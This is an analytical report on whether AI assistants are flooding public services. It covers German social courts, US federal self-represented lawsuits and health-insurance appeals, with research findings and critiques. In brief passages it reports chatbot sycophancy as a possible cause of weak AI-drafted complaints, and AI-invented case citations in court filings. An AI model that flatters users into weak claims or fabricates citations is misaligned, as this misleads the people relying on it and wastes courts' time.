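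Most of the data needed to answer this question is missing. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for several years. In the 12 series the researchers plot, some increases begin around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but others begin earlier. Germany keeps no statistics on AI-written submissions to its social courts, and Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that the court's estimates rest on judges' experience. When members of parliament asked whether such submissions were increasing in the country's other courts, the federal government replied that it had no concrete findings.

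Schmitz and colleagues accept most of these limits. They make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused or how common flooding is, and they think their method misses many real cases and may include some false ones. They instructed the models only in English, which may have made searches in other languages less thorough, and no second person independently classified the cases.

However, a substantial effect would not be surprising. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent, even though the app only made requests easier to send. About 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini already involve help with government, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

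They recommend studying how volumes change over time, asking citizens whether they used AI, and analysing records of what people ask their assistants to do. Researchers can also examine public submissions, as they have begun to do for US federal courts. A comparison within one country would be especially useful. If AI is responsible, requests should grow faster for services that accept free text than for similar ones that use short forms, and faster among people without lawyers than among those who have them. Growth caused by hardship should be more even across these groups. Researchers would then need to follow a random sample of the additional requests to see how many were justified.

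### Which services are most exposed?

In the serious cases that the researchers found, each successful request brings the applicant money or obliges the office to do a lot of work, and only the difficulty of applying had protected the office. Schmitz and colleagues used these cases, earlier surges and theory to build a risk matrix with 13 factors. Some affect how likely a flood is, and the others affect how much harm it would do. The table groups the factors and uses the German social courts as an example.

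| Factor | Risk is higher when | German social courts |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability and access | Assistants can do the task and most people can afford them | A free chatbot can draft a submission |
| How people apply | The service accepts free text online | People can send long texts electronically |
| Effort before AI | Applying was difficult | Legal writing was hard and lawyers were scarce |
| Possible gain | Success is worth a lot | Often the money a household lives on |
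| Spare capacity | Staff process unstructured requests by hand | Judges read every submission |
| Legal duties | The office must deal fully with every request | Courts must decide even hopeless cases |
| Room in the budget | Planners assumed low demand, or each success is expensive | Staffing plans assumed falling numbers |

An annual tax return has one built-in protection because each person can file only one. The matrix is untested, since the researchers did not place their 84 cases in it or check whether it predicts which services get into trouble.

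Schmitz and colleagues conclude that services that pay well but are hard to apply to face the greatest risk in the near future. This may need refining, because the size of the payment also affects who the new applicants are. If an assistant cuts the effort of a form from the equivalent of £100 to £2, as before, the break-even chance for a £5,000 benefit falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. Hardly anyone with a reasonable case was put off by the original form, so the new applicants are mainly people with almost no chance of success. For a £150 refund, the break-even chance falls from 67 percent to 1.3 percent, which could bring in many more people, including some with good claims.

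The number of new applicants therefore depends mostly on how large the old obstacle was compared with the prize. A large prize affects the damage more than the number of applicants, because each award costs more and each decision needs more care. Social courts face both problems, because the benefits are valuable but the obstacle was even larger for somebody who could not write a legal argument or find a lawyer.

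### How serious is the strain?

Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects moderate so far. They found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax the legal duty to respond, but less strain than organised mass comment campaigns caused in the past. They think a collapse of services is unlikely, partly because governments can react quickly with measures such as fees, which German justice ministers are now considering for the social courts. Some coverage has been more alarming. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* says the researchers warned that public authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly.

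The German courts fit the calmer assessment for 2025, when delays hardly grew. But the dataset's yearly figures end there, before the largest increases. In the first quarter of 2026, 23 percent of new cases in Hesse were urgent, up from an average of 15 percent in 2025. That works out at about 1,400 urgent applications, compared with a quarterly average of about 760 in 2025.

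## Has AI brought more people to court without a lawyer, and do they win?

US federal courts record every civil case they receive, whether each side has a lawyer, and how the case ends, so they provide better evidence than most of the services that Schmitz and colleagues studied. People have had the right to sue in these courts without a lawyer since 1789, but for decades only about one case in nine involved someone who represented themselves.

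Writing the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, was a large part of the difficulty of suing without a lawyer. A federal complaint must explain why the court has the power to hear the dispute, name a legal basis for the claim, and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. Most state courts only require a complaint to tell the other side what the dispute is about. Federal judges must read complaints by self-represented people charitably, but still dismiss many.

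Filing in federal court also costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, unless the court waives the fee for someone who can't afford it. AI assistants made complaints easy to write but didn't change the fee, which is now the main obstacle to filing for most people. People with a waiver can file with little money or effort, though pursuing the case afterwards can still take a lot of work.

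### How many more people sue without a lawyer?

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' petitions and organised mass lawsuits. The share of self-represented cases stayed at around 11 percent until 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in the year that ended in September 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

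The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not fall, so there is no sign that large numbers of people dropped their lawyers to use a chatbot, although new clients could have replaced those who did. Nearly all of the growth in self-representation came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled to 39,167 a year, while cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

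The growth was concentrated in types of case that rely largely on standard documents, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex", and found that self-representation rose sharply in the simple group but hardly changed in the complex group, which includes patents and product liability. However, they classified a type as simple if people had often represented themselves in it before AI, so anything that pushed more people to sue alone, including hardship, might have shown up in the simple group first.

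A second study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million filings without sorting cases in this way. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer (known as "pro se" plaintiffs) rose by 7.4 percentage points in civil rights cases but by only 0.1 points in intellectual property cases.

Vermont had the most extreme increase, from about 45 self-represented cases a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from immigrants who had waited a long time for a decision on a green card or another application and asked the court to order the immigration agency to decide. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide whose author had Microsoft's Copilot draft the lawsuit and then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. AI helped these applicants use the courts to get through the agency's queue. Leaving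 out Vermont makes little difference to the national figures.

Self-represented cases also involve more activity than before. A court's docket lists the events in a case, such as motions, replies and orders. In the 54 of 94 district courts with full records, self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 generated 158 percent more docket entries in their first 180 days than the quarterly average before AI. The increase is partly due to a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. The cases did not take longer to finish.

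### Did AI write the complaints?

Shah and Levy checked for AI use by running Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers as well as by self-represented people, who are underrepresented in the public archive the researchers used. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the share among their complaints is higher than these figures.

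Stanford researchers found signs of AI in 72 percent of complaints filed by people without lawyers in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from 19 percent in 2024, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of complaints filed by lawyers there also showed such signs.

Cohen-Sasson ranked 12,842 complaints from people without lawyers on each of three signs of AI drafting: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints with a high combined score were flagged. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase in flagged complaints since then. That increase was 13.9 percent of freely written complaints but 4.3 percent of complaints on court forms, which leave less room for AI to write whole passages.

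Most plaintiffs who filed the flagged complaints were new to this kind of lawsuit. About 79 percent of freely written complaints with signs of AI came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of those without. Habitual litigants filing more often therefore cannot account for most AI-drafted complaints. The flagged group may also include slightly more women, but Cohen-Sasson inferred gender from first names, and the difference could be due to chance.

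The additional self-represented plaintiffs do not seem to be especially poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterwards. Combined with the study's case numbers, these shares imply that lawsuits with a waiver increased by about 31 percent and lawsuits without one by about 72 percent. If the fee were the main remaining obstacle, lawsuits with a waiver should have grown faster, because people with a waiver have almost nothing left to pay once drafting is cheap. The share with a waiver may have fallen because better-off people use AI more, or because courts became stricter about waivers.

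### How the cases end

Results for recent lawsuits are easy to misread because many are still open. Suppose judges dismiss weak lawsuits after three months and defendants settle strong ones after fifteen. Among lawsuits filed six months ago, only the weak ones would be finished. Comparing finished lawsuits from that group with older ones would make the recent lawsuits look much weaker, even if their quality hadn't changed.

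Shah and Levy correct for this by looking only at cases that finished within 180 days of filing. Their data end on 31 December 2025, so they exclude cases filed fewer than 180 days before then. They leave out a 2018 case that settled after a year, just as they have to leave out a 2025 case that is still open.

| Result within 180 days of filing | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
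| The two sides settled | About 20% | About 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The mix of outcomes changed little while the number of cases that finished in this window doubled, from about 2,000 to more than 4,000 a quarter. Settlements rose from about 390 to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. If the people who would have sued anyway did as well as before, roughly a quarter of the newcomers' finished cases ended in a settlement and 65 percent in a dismissal. On that assumption, the newcomers did about as well as earlier litigants, whose results were already poor.

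The fall in losses from 19 to 13 percent probably reflects, in part, a smaller share of self-represented defendants. The figures seem to include these defendants, who can lose only if the court rules against them, because a dismissal ends the case in their favour. Cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from about 19 percent of all self-represented cases to 9 percent. That would reduce the share of losses and increase the share of dismissals even if plaintiffs did no better or worse.

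Settlements are also an imperfect sign of a good claim. The data do not include settlement amounts, and a company may pay a small sum to end a lawsuit that would cost more to defend. This comparison also leaves out cases that take longer than 180 days, which probably make up more than half of recent self-represented cases. Strong claims may be more common among those slower cases.

### Do AI-drafted complaints fare better?

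Complaints with signs of AI look more professional but seem to do worse. Cohen-Sasson found a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words in the flagged complaints, compared with 4.4 in the others. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8 percent, compared with 39.0 percent).

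When a court ruled clearly for one side, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent of the time and other plaintiffs won 8.4 percent. But the 6.4 percent is only three wins in 47 rulings, and one more win would have eliminated the difference.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the higher dismissal rate. AI may be better at supplying citations than at turning a person's circumstances into the plausible claim federal judges look for. Easier drafting may attract people with weaker cases. Chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which AI researchers call sycophancy, may also lead to more weak claims. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson describes the loss of two filters: the work of drafting, and the lawyer who used to warn people that their case was weak.

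The study's method may also explain some of the 7.5-point gap in dismissals. Unlike Shah and Levy, the study compares finished cases without giving each one the same amount of time. AI drafting became more common every year, so the flagged complaints are newer on average, and the newer cases that have already finished are disproportionately quick dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that open cases may distort the results. Some of the gap may disappear once more cases have finished.

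The two studies are compatible even if the gap is real. If about 14 percent of complaints came from AI and those were 7.5 points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's table.

### Is AI really the cause?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* accuses Shah and Levy of crediting AI with a rise that may have other causes. Shah and Levy argue only that the rise is difficult to explain if AI played no part. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone gained access to AI models at the same time, so there was no group without AI for comparison.

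The Georgetown response points out that filings began to rise in 2021, well before ChatGPT. In one of Shah and Levy's two datasets, the self-represented share did rise from 12.5 percent in 2021 to 14.1 percent in 2022, but this only returned it to its pre-pandemic level in 2019. It then reached 19.9 percent in 2025. (This dataset gives higher shares than the one behind the headline figures.) Cohen-Sasson found that the share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about 3 points a year afterwards, and that allowing for the pandemic barely changed the result.

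Another possible cause is debt. Georgetown Law notes that US household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that people who fall behind on payments get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Debt lawsuits would mainly produce more self-represented defendants, but their number fell. Hardship can also create plaintiffs, such as people who lose a job and sue for discrimination, or who sue to stop a foreclosure. According to the response, self-represented filings grew by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, around the time of the Great Recession, so hardship could still be part of the cause.

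The Georgetown response also blames the increase on weaker federal enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits. People who might once have relied on these agencies may now sue for themselves. But the change of administration in January 2025 cannot explain cases filed in 2024, when the annual total was already about 8,300 above its old average, or 45 percent of the increase reached by 2025. Reduced enforcement could explain part of the rest, but neither study tested this.

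Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points. If either hardship or easier drafting were enough to bring people to court without a lawyer, that share should have risen.

Later research supports the doubts about AI detectors raised in the response. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that a single detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers adjusted their own method using filings in which judges had found invented citations. Shah and Levy have a partial defence, because Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023. It would have flagged more of them if it regularly mistook legal language or the writing of non-native speakers for AI. It may still miss AI-written text that people have edited, which would make the 18 percent figure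 too low.

But even a perfect detector of AI-written filings could not show whether someone would have sued without AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, which does research to support state courts, told Law360 Pulse that nobody has been able to answer that question. His colleague Diane Robinson is somewhat more willing to suspect AI in state courts. She notes in Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that contract cases are increasing while injury and property cases are not, and she sees nothing in the economy to explain this. The additional complaints could come from self-represented people or from debt collectors who file in bulk.

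### Who is adding to the courts' work?

Georgetown Law objects most strongly to the word "burden", which it thinks blames poor people for using the only help they can afford. Shah and Levy use the word to mean the amount of work that reaches the courts, including work from justified lawsuits. But their own figures support the complaint that they focus too much on people without lawyers. Docket entries per case also rose by 23 percent when both sides had lawyers, and there are about five times as many of those cases.

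Most of the additional docket entries probably come from cases in which everyone has a lawyer. If the figures per case held in every district, those cases would add about 1.1 million entries a year, and self-represented cases roughly 0.6 million. A judge may need longer to deal with an entry from someone who does not know the rules, so these totals do not show which kind of case takes up more of a court's time.

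### What had the old filter kept out?

In Shah and Levy's figures, the newcomers did about as well as earlier litigants. They should have done much worse if the difficulty of drafting had mainly kept out weak claims, and better if it had mainly kept out strong ones. The result suggests that this difficulty reduced the number of lawsuits but kept out weak and strong claims in roughly the same proportions as it let through.

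The fee may help explain why the newcomers' cases were not weaker. German social courts charge claimants nothing, and the additional urgent applications there seem to have succeeded somewhat less often than earlier ones. This explanation is only a guess, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations but found nobody to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He and his son used AI to bring the lawsuits themselves, and Law360 Pulse reports that they have partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed. But *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) quotes lawyers who describe a wave of self-represented lawsuits against companies that manage mortgages, with arguments that courts have already rejected and invented citations.

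Filed cases alone cannot establish what the filter did, because they leave out people who still do not sue, and a court's decision is an unreliable guide to whether a claim was justified. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI. The court dismissed her case, although he thought a lawyer could have won her something. Her case counts as a dismissal in the statistics, but she may be someone the old filter would have wrongly kept out.

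The average can also hide opposite changes. AI may have helped people who would have sued anyway to reach more settlements, while the newcomers brought weaker claims. To separate these effects, researchers would need lawyers to judge a random sample of complaints on the facts, without knowing who had used AI. They would also need to compare those complaints with similar disputes that never reached a court.

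### How courts have responded

Courts have mostly accepted that people will use AI. The Illinois Supreme Court allows it in filings that meet existing legal and ethical standards, according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026). A few months after that policy took effect, a judge who helped prepare it received a filing with an invented case. Other state courts and bar associations are issuing guidance.

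Federal courts have no common rule on AI. Shah and Levy write that most district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, though they give no source for this. An attempt to write national rules has stalled over how to define AI and how much work the rules would create for lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving it.

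Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* cites one count of about 712 court decisions worldwide on AI-invented material, some 90 percent of them written in 2025. Many of the offenders are lawyers. In September 2026 three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for "frivolous, scattershot arguments" written with AI, according to Wilkins (2026), *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*. Judges have also rebuked people who represent themselves. Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed one lawsuit and wrote that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court".

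Scott Varholak, the chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court, is more lenient. He has not punished any self-represented people for invented citations, because they lack lawyers' research tools and are trying to make the best case they can. In Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), Varholak predicts that his court will receive twice its usual 3,500 civil cases this year, and blames both AI-assisted lawsuits and a surge in petitions from immigration detainees. About 100 of these petitions arrive each week, enough to account for the whole increase in eight months. But district judges handle those petitions, while magistrate judges like Varholak receive most motions from self-represented people. He says these people now file longer motions and often object to routine rulings that nobody used to challenge.

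## What happens when anyone can appeal a refused medical claim?

A court saves little by discouraging one claimant, but a US health insurer may save thousands of dollars. The insurer decides how much paperwork doctors and patients must complete, and when they give up, it keeps the money it would have spent on treatment. (In the self-funded plans that many employers run, the employer pays for treatment and gets the savings.) In Alexander's imagined case of the $10,000 drug, the phone calls sorted patients by need. A real insurer saves money whoever gives up, so it has little reason to check whether its paperwork also sorts patients by need.

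### From denial to appeal

Prior authorisation means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor fills in a form, often attaches medical records and waits for an answer. An insurer can also deny a claim, refusing to pay for a treatment after the patient has received it. A patient or doctor who disagrees can file an internal appeal, asking the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer refuses again, an independent body may overrule it in an external review.

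Access to external review depends on the type of insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of people on Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. When one of these plans rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. People with marketplace plans, which they buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, must request a review. Only 34 percent of them knew they could, according to a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

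The table combines figures from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| | Marketplace plans, 2024 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures cover | Bills after treatment, within the plan's network | Requests before treatment |
| Number of decisions | 451 million | 52.8 million |
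| Share denied | 19% | 7.7%, fully or partly |
| Share of denials appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 34% | 80.7%, fully or partly |

Patients appealed about three of every 1,000 marketplace denials and won one. Patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials and won 93. Marketplace patients took at least 5,881 cases to external review, about 4 percent of the denials insurers had upheld.

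The marketplace figure exaggerates how readily patients give up. Administrative problems, such as duplicate bills and missing information, made up 25 percent of the reasons insurers recorded for denials, while lack of medical need made up only 5 percent. If a clinic sends a new bill instead of correcting the old one, the old one still counts as a denial even if the insurer pays the new one. Surveys of patients find that fewer give up. In one by the Commonwealth Fund, cited by the HealthWell Foundation (2026), more than half of the people who had been refused coverage said that neither they nor their doctor had challenged the decision, which is still far below the marketplace figure of 99.7 percent.

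In 2025 the largest insurers denied 12 percent of non-urgent prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage and 18 percent in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). When people appealed, insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials in Medicare Advantage and 43 percent in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage denial rate may not really have risen from the earlier figure of 7.7 percent to 12 percent, because KFF weighted the newer figure by membership. That gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which has many members and receives few requests per member but denies a large share of them.

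### Why successful appeals don't mean that most denials are wrong

A success rate of four in five on appeal does not mean that four in five denials were mistakes, because people choose which denials to appeal, and a doctor is more likely to take the trouble when the case is strong. The appeal may also include a record that was missing from the original request, in which case the insurer's first decision was reasonable on the evidence it had. In Medicare Advantage, automatic external review may also raise the success rate by giving insurers a reason to look carefully at appeals before an outsider does.

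A random sample of denials isn't skewed by who chooses to appeal. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reported in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* that 13 percent of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample came from 15 large insurers in 2019, according to AHA's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022).

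That year, people appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials and won just over 80 percent of those appeals, so they successfully appealed about six in every 100 denials. If every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial, appeals corrected about six of the 13 denials in every 100 that broke the rules and left the other seven in place.

More appeals could correct some wrongful denials. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent, yet the success rate stayed above 80 percent. That rate should have fallen if the additional appeals had been much weaker. But it can't stay that high if appeals become routine. Suppose that 13 percent of denials are still wrong and that insurers reverse only those. If people appealed half of all denials, at most 26 percent of the appeals could succeed.

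Denials of some kinds of care look harder to defend. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where many patients recover after leaving hospital. People appealed 18 percent of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). Insurers therefore reversed about 17 of every 100 denials, and nobody knows how many of the 82 that people didn't appeal would also have been reversed.

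Patients appealed more often, about a third of the time, when insurers refused admission to rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. Insurers reversed 43 percent and 36 percent of those denials, respectively, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. One would expect a lower success rate when more people appeal, although the kinds of care also differ. A group representing Medicare Advantage plans told MedCity News (2026) that the data are out of date because insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations across all their markets.

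### When paperwork saves more than it costs

The best evidence that hassle of this kind can save more than it costs comes from Medicare's drug plans. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied low-income people whom Medicare had randomly assigned to a plan. These people pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price hardly affects what they take. Plans differ in which drugs need prior authorisation, and 91 percent of them stayed in the plan Medicare had picked. The researchers could therefore compare similar people in the same region and year who did and didn't need approval for a particular drug.

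Requiring approval reduced the number of people who took a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of those deterred took a related drug instead, and the rest took none. The substitutes were usually much cheaper, so they offset only about 14 percent of the savings. Between 2007 and 2015, the approval rules saved about $96 per person a year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending, and cost doctors and insurers about $10 in paperwork.

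Brot and colleagues had no direct data on paperwork, so they used earlier estimates that put the total cost of a request at about $22. Their conclusion doesn't depend much on that number. Even if a request cost $200 and insurers rejected 15 percent of them, the rules would have saved about as much as they cost. But the insurers had mostly required approval for expensive drugs that few people take. If they had required it for every drug they covered, the paperwork would probably have cost more than it saved.

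Most of the reduction seems to have come from requests that doctors never made. Brot and colleagues assume that insurers rejected about 4 percent of requests. On that assumption, out of 100 patients who would otherwise have taken a drug, 73 still got it, the insurer turned down about three, and about 24 never had a request submitted. Some patients probably learned at the pharmacy that they needed approval and never went back to the doctor. If an AI assistant filed those 24 requests, the insurer would have to pay for the drugs or reject far more requests.

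Whether the rules were worthwhile depends on what those patients lost, which is much less certain. Brot and colleagues estimate that patients would have paid about $56 a year for the drugs they went without if the rules deterred those who valued the drugs least, but about $207 if the rules deterred people at random. The net saving of $86 lies between the two. The effect on health is also unclear, since the results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in deaths to a 14 percent rise. Brot and colleagues don't measure the time patients spent on the process or the worry it caused them. They also count everything the insurer didn't spend as a saving, although a drug may cost far less to make than the insurer pays for it.

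A study of physical therapy suggests that reviewing requests sorts patients by need better than hassle does. In 2006 Medicare capped its spending on therapy at $1,740 per patient a year, but allowed more for patients whose therapists could document a medical need. Gandhi and Shi (2025), in *Screening Through Soft Spending Limits*, found that the cap reduced spending by 8 percent without measurable harm to health. Medicare's denials, which fell mainly on patients with less need, accounted for 58 percent of the savings. The other 42 percent came from patients who stopped just short of the cap, and they needed therapy about as much as those who continued.

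Removing that hassle would therefore have cost money without making targeting worse, as long as Medicare could still review the extra requests properly. It might also have made the system fairer. Gandhi and Shi found that patients of small practices were 55 percent more likely to be denied than equally needy patients of large ones, because small practices were slower to learn what to document. Poor patients and those from minority groups used small practices more often. An assistant that knows the documentation rules could help those practices catch up.

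### Tools that write the appeal

Several organisations now offer AI tools for appeals. Fight Health Insurance, which Holden Karau created after personally fighting denials, writes appeal letters tailored to the user's case and is free for patients, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI Tool Fight Health Insurance Goes Viral*. Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, has a free AI tool that analyses the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and drafts an appeal. In October 2025 it was developing a voice assistant to phone insurers for patients (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). The company Claimable started with rheumatology appeals and then added appeals for weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy.

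Sheer Health uses both staff and AI to answer questions about bills and coverage for free, and patients can pay the company to challenge a denial for them, according to POZ's *AI vs. AI*. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes software for doctors that summarises a patient's visit and generates material for authorisation requests. Besides removing hassle, the same software can help a clinic choose billing codes that pay more.

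Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of AI-written appeals, which people can draft with any general chatbot as well as with specialised tools. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and comparable figures for later years are not yet available.

Evidence of results is weaker still. CareYaya's *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health* gives Counterforce a 70 percent success rate "across thousands of denials", but one of Counterforce's founders also runs CareYaya. There appears to be no independent study of this or any similar tool. Even if the figure is accurate, its meaning depends on which patients used the tool, because it would be twice the usual success rate for marketplace claims but below the usual rate in Medicare Advantage. A fair test would offer help to a random half of a group of people with recent denials,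 then compare how many in each half eventually got their treatment.

### What a doubtful denial is worth to the insurer

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims of $1,000 each on doubtful grounds, and patients would win 60 percent of appeals. Each appeal costs the insurer $100 to handle. The last column of the table shows how much the insurer saves compared with paying every claim.

| Share of denials appealed | Appeals | Patients who win | Insurer's gain |
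|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | $993,000 |
| 11.5% | 115 | 69 | $919,500 |
| 50% | 500 | 300 | $650,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 600 | $300,000 |

When the appeal rate rises from 1 to 50 percent, 50 times as many patients get their money, but the insurer still keeps about two-thirds of its gain from the denials. Even if everyone appealed, the denials would be profitable, because an insurer that loses an appeal pays only what it would have paid in the first place.

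But more appeals would make penalties much more practical. At an appeal rate of 1 percent, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $165,500 for every appeal it lost in order to remove its gain. At 50 percent, a fine of about $2,170 would be enough.

Appeals take a larger share of the insurer's gain when claims are small. If each claim is worth $100 and the other numbers stay the same, the gain falls from $98,400 at a 1 percent appeal rate to $20,000 at 50 percent, mostly because of the cost of handling appeals. If the insurer uses AI to cut that cost to $10 per appeal, its gain at the 50 percent rate rises to $65,000, which recovers more than half the loss.

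A real insurer also has to consider its reputation, and patients who miss treatment may cost it more later. Even so, denials that nobody appeals can save insurers a lot of money. Archelle Georgiou, a former chief medical officer at UnitedHealth, estimated that two Medicare Advantage plans, from UnitedHealth and Humana, save $100 million a year this way, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

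### When both sides automate

In a survey of 93 insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84 percent used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorisation. This can get patients faster answers. In 2025 the typical non-urgent request got an answer within about a day, and KFF thinks technology is part of the reason. But many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*.

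Some patients have brought class actions accusing insurers of using algorithms to deny care without considering their individual circumstances. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Michelle Mello, one of the Stanford researchers, warns that a model trained on the decisions of a "bad human system" could reproduce its wrongful denials or make them worse. Mello adds that the researchers also found real benefits.

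Automation can start an escalation between insurers and doctors by reducing the work each side has to do. When reviewing a request takes staff time, an insurer does best to require approval only for expensive treatments, as in the drug plans that Brot and colleagues studied. If AI makes reviews almost free, the insurer can require approval for cheap treatments as well. Doctors can then use AI to answer the additional demands, and to request treatments that once wouldn't have seemed worth the paperwork.

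Insurers receive more weak requests and deny more of them, and patients' software appeals the denials. Neither side can easily stop alone, because a clinic that went back to writing its own appeals would lose money to insurers that deny automatically, and an insurer that read everything by hand would fall behind. Each document costs almost nothing to produce, but the software, the disputes and the more lucrative billing codes add to the cost of care. In *The AI Arms Race*, Pennic (2026) reports a warning from the Peterson Health Technology Institute that such "bot wars" are already inflating medical costs.

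Insurers can also respond by approving part of a request instead of refusing all of it. Data from Silna, a company that sells AI software to clinics, show that large insurers denied fewer than 1 percent of requests outright but partially approved about 15 percent of requests for physical, occupational and speech therapy. Axios' *Why prior authorization woes haven't disappeared* (2026) notes that the data cover a small part of the market. An insurer that approves ten therapy sessions out of 14 leaves the patient only four to appeal over, which may not seem worth the effort even with an AI assistant.

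### Legal limits on automated denials

When Medicare Advantage insurers decide whether care is medically necessary, federal rules forbid them to use software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, only a person with suitable expertise may decide to deny care. But the federal government is also experimenting with automation. Since January 2026 it has paid technology companies to use AI in prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare in six states.

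A growing number of states have passed their own laws on insurers' use of AI. Illinois bars insurers from relying solely on an algorithm to deny care as medically unnecessary and requires a clinician to make that decision. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time, and Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI. Such laws mostly cover decisions about medical need and may not apply when software rejects a claim because of a missing document or an excluded service. Medical need accounted for only 5 percent of recorded reasons for marketplace denials, so an insurer could automate many other denials without breaking these laws.

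State laws also don't cover most workers insured through their jobs, because federal law largely exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules. Those plans must give every claim a "full and fair" review, but regulators have not said what that means when AI does the reviewing. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers cumbersome, which could remove some existing protections.

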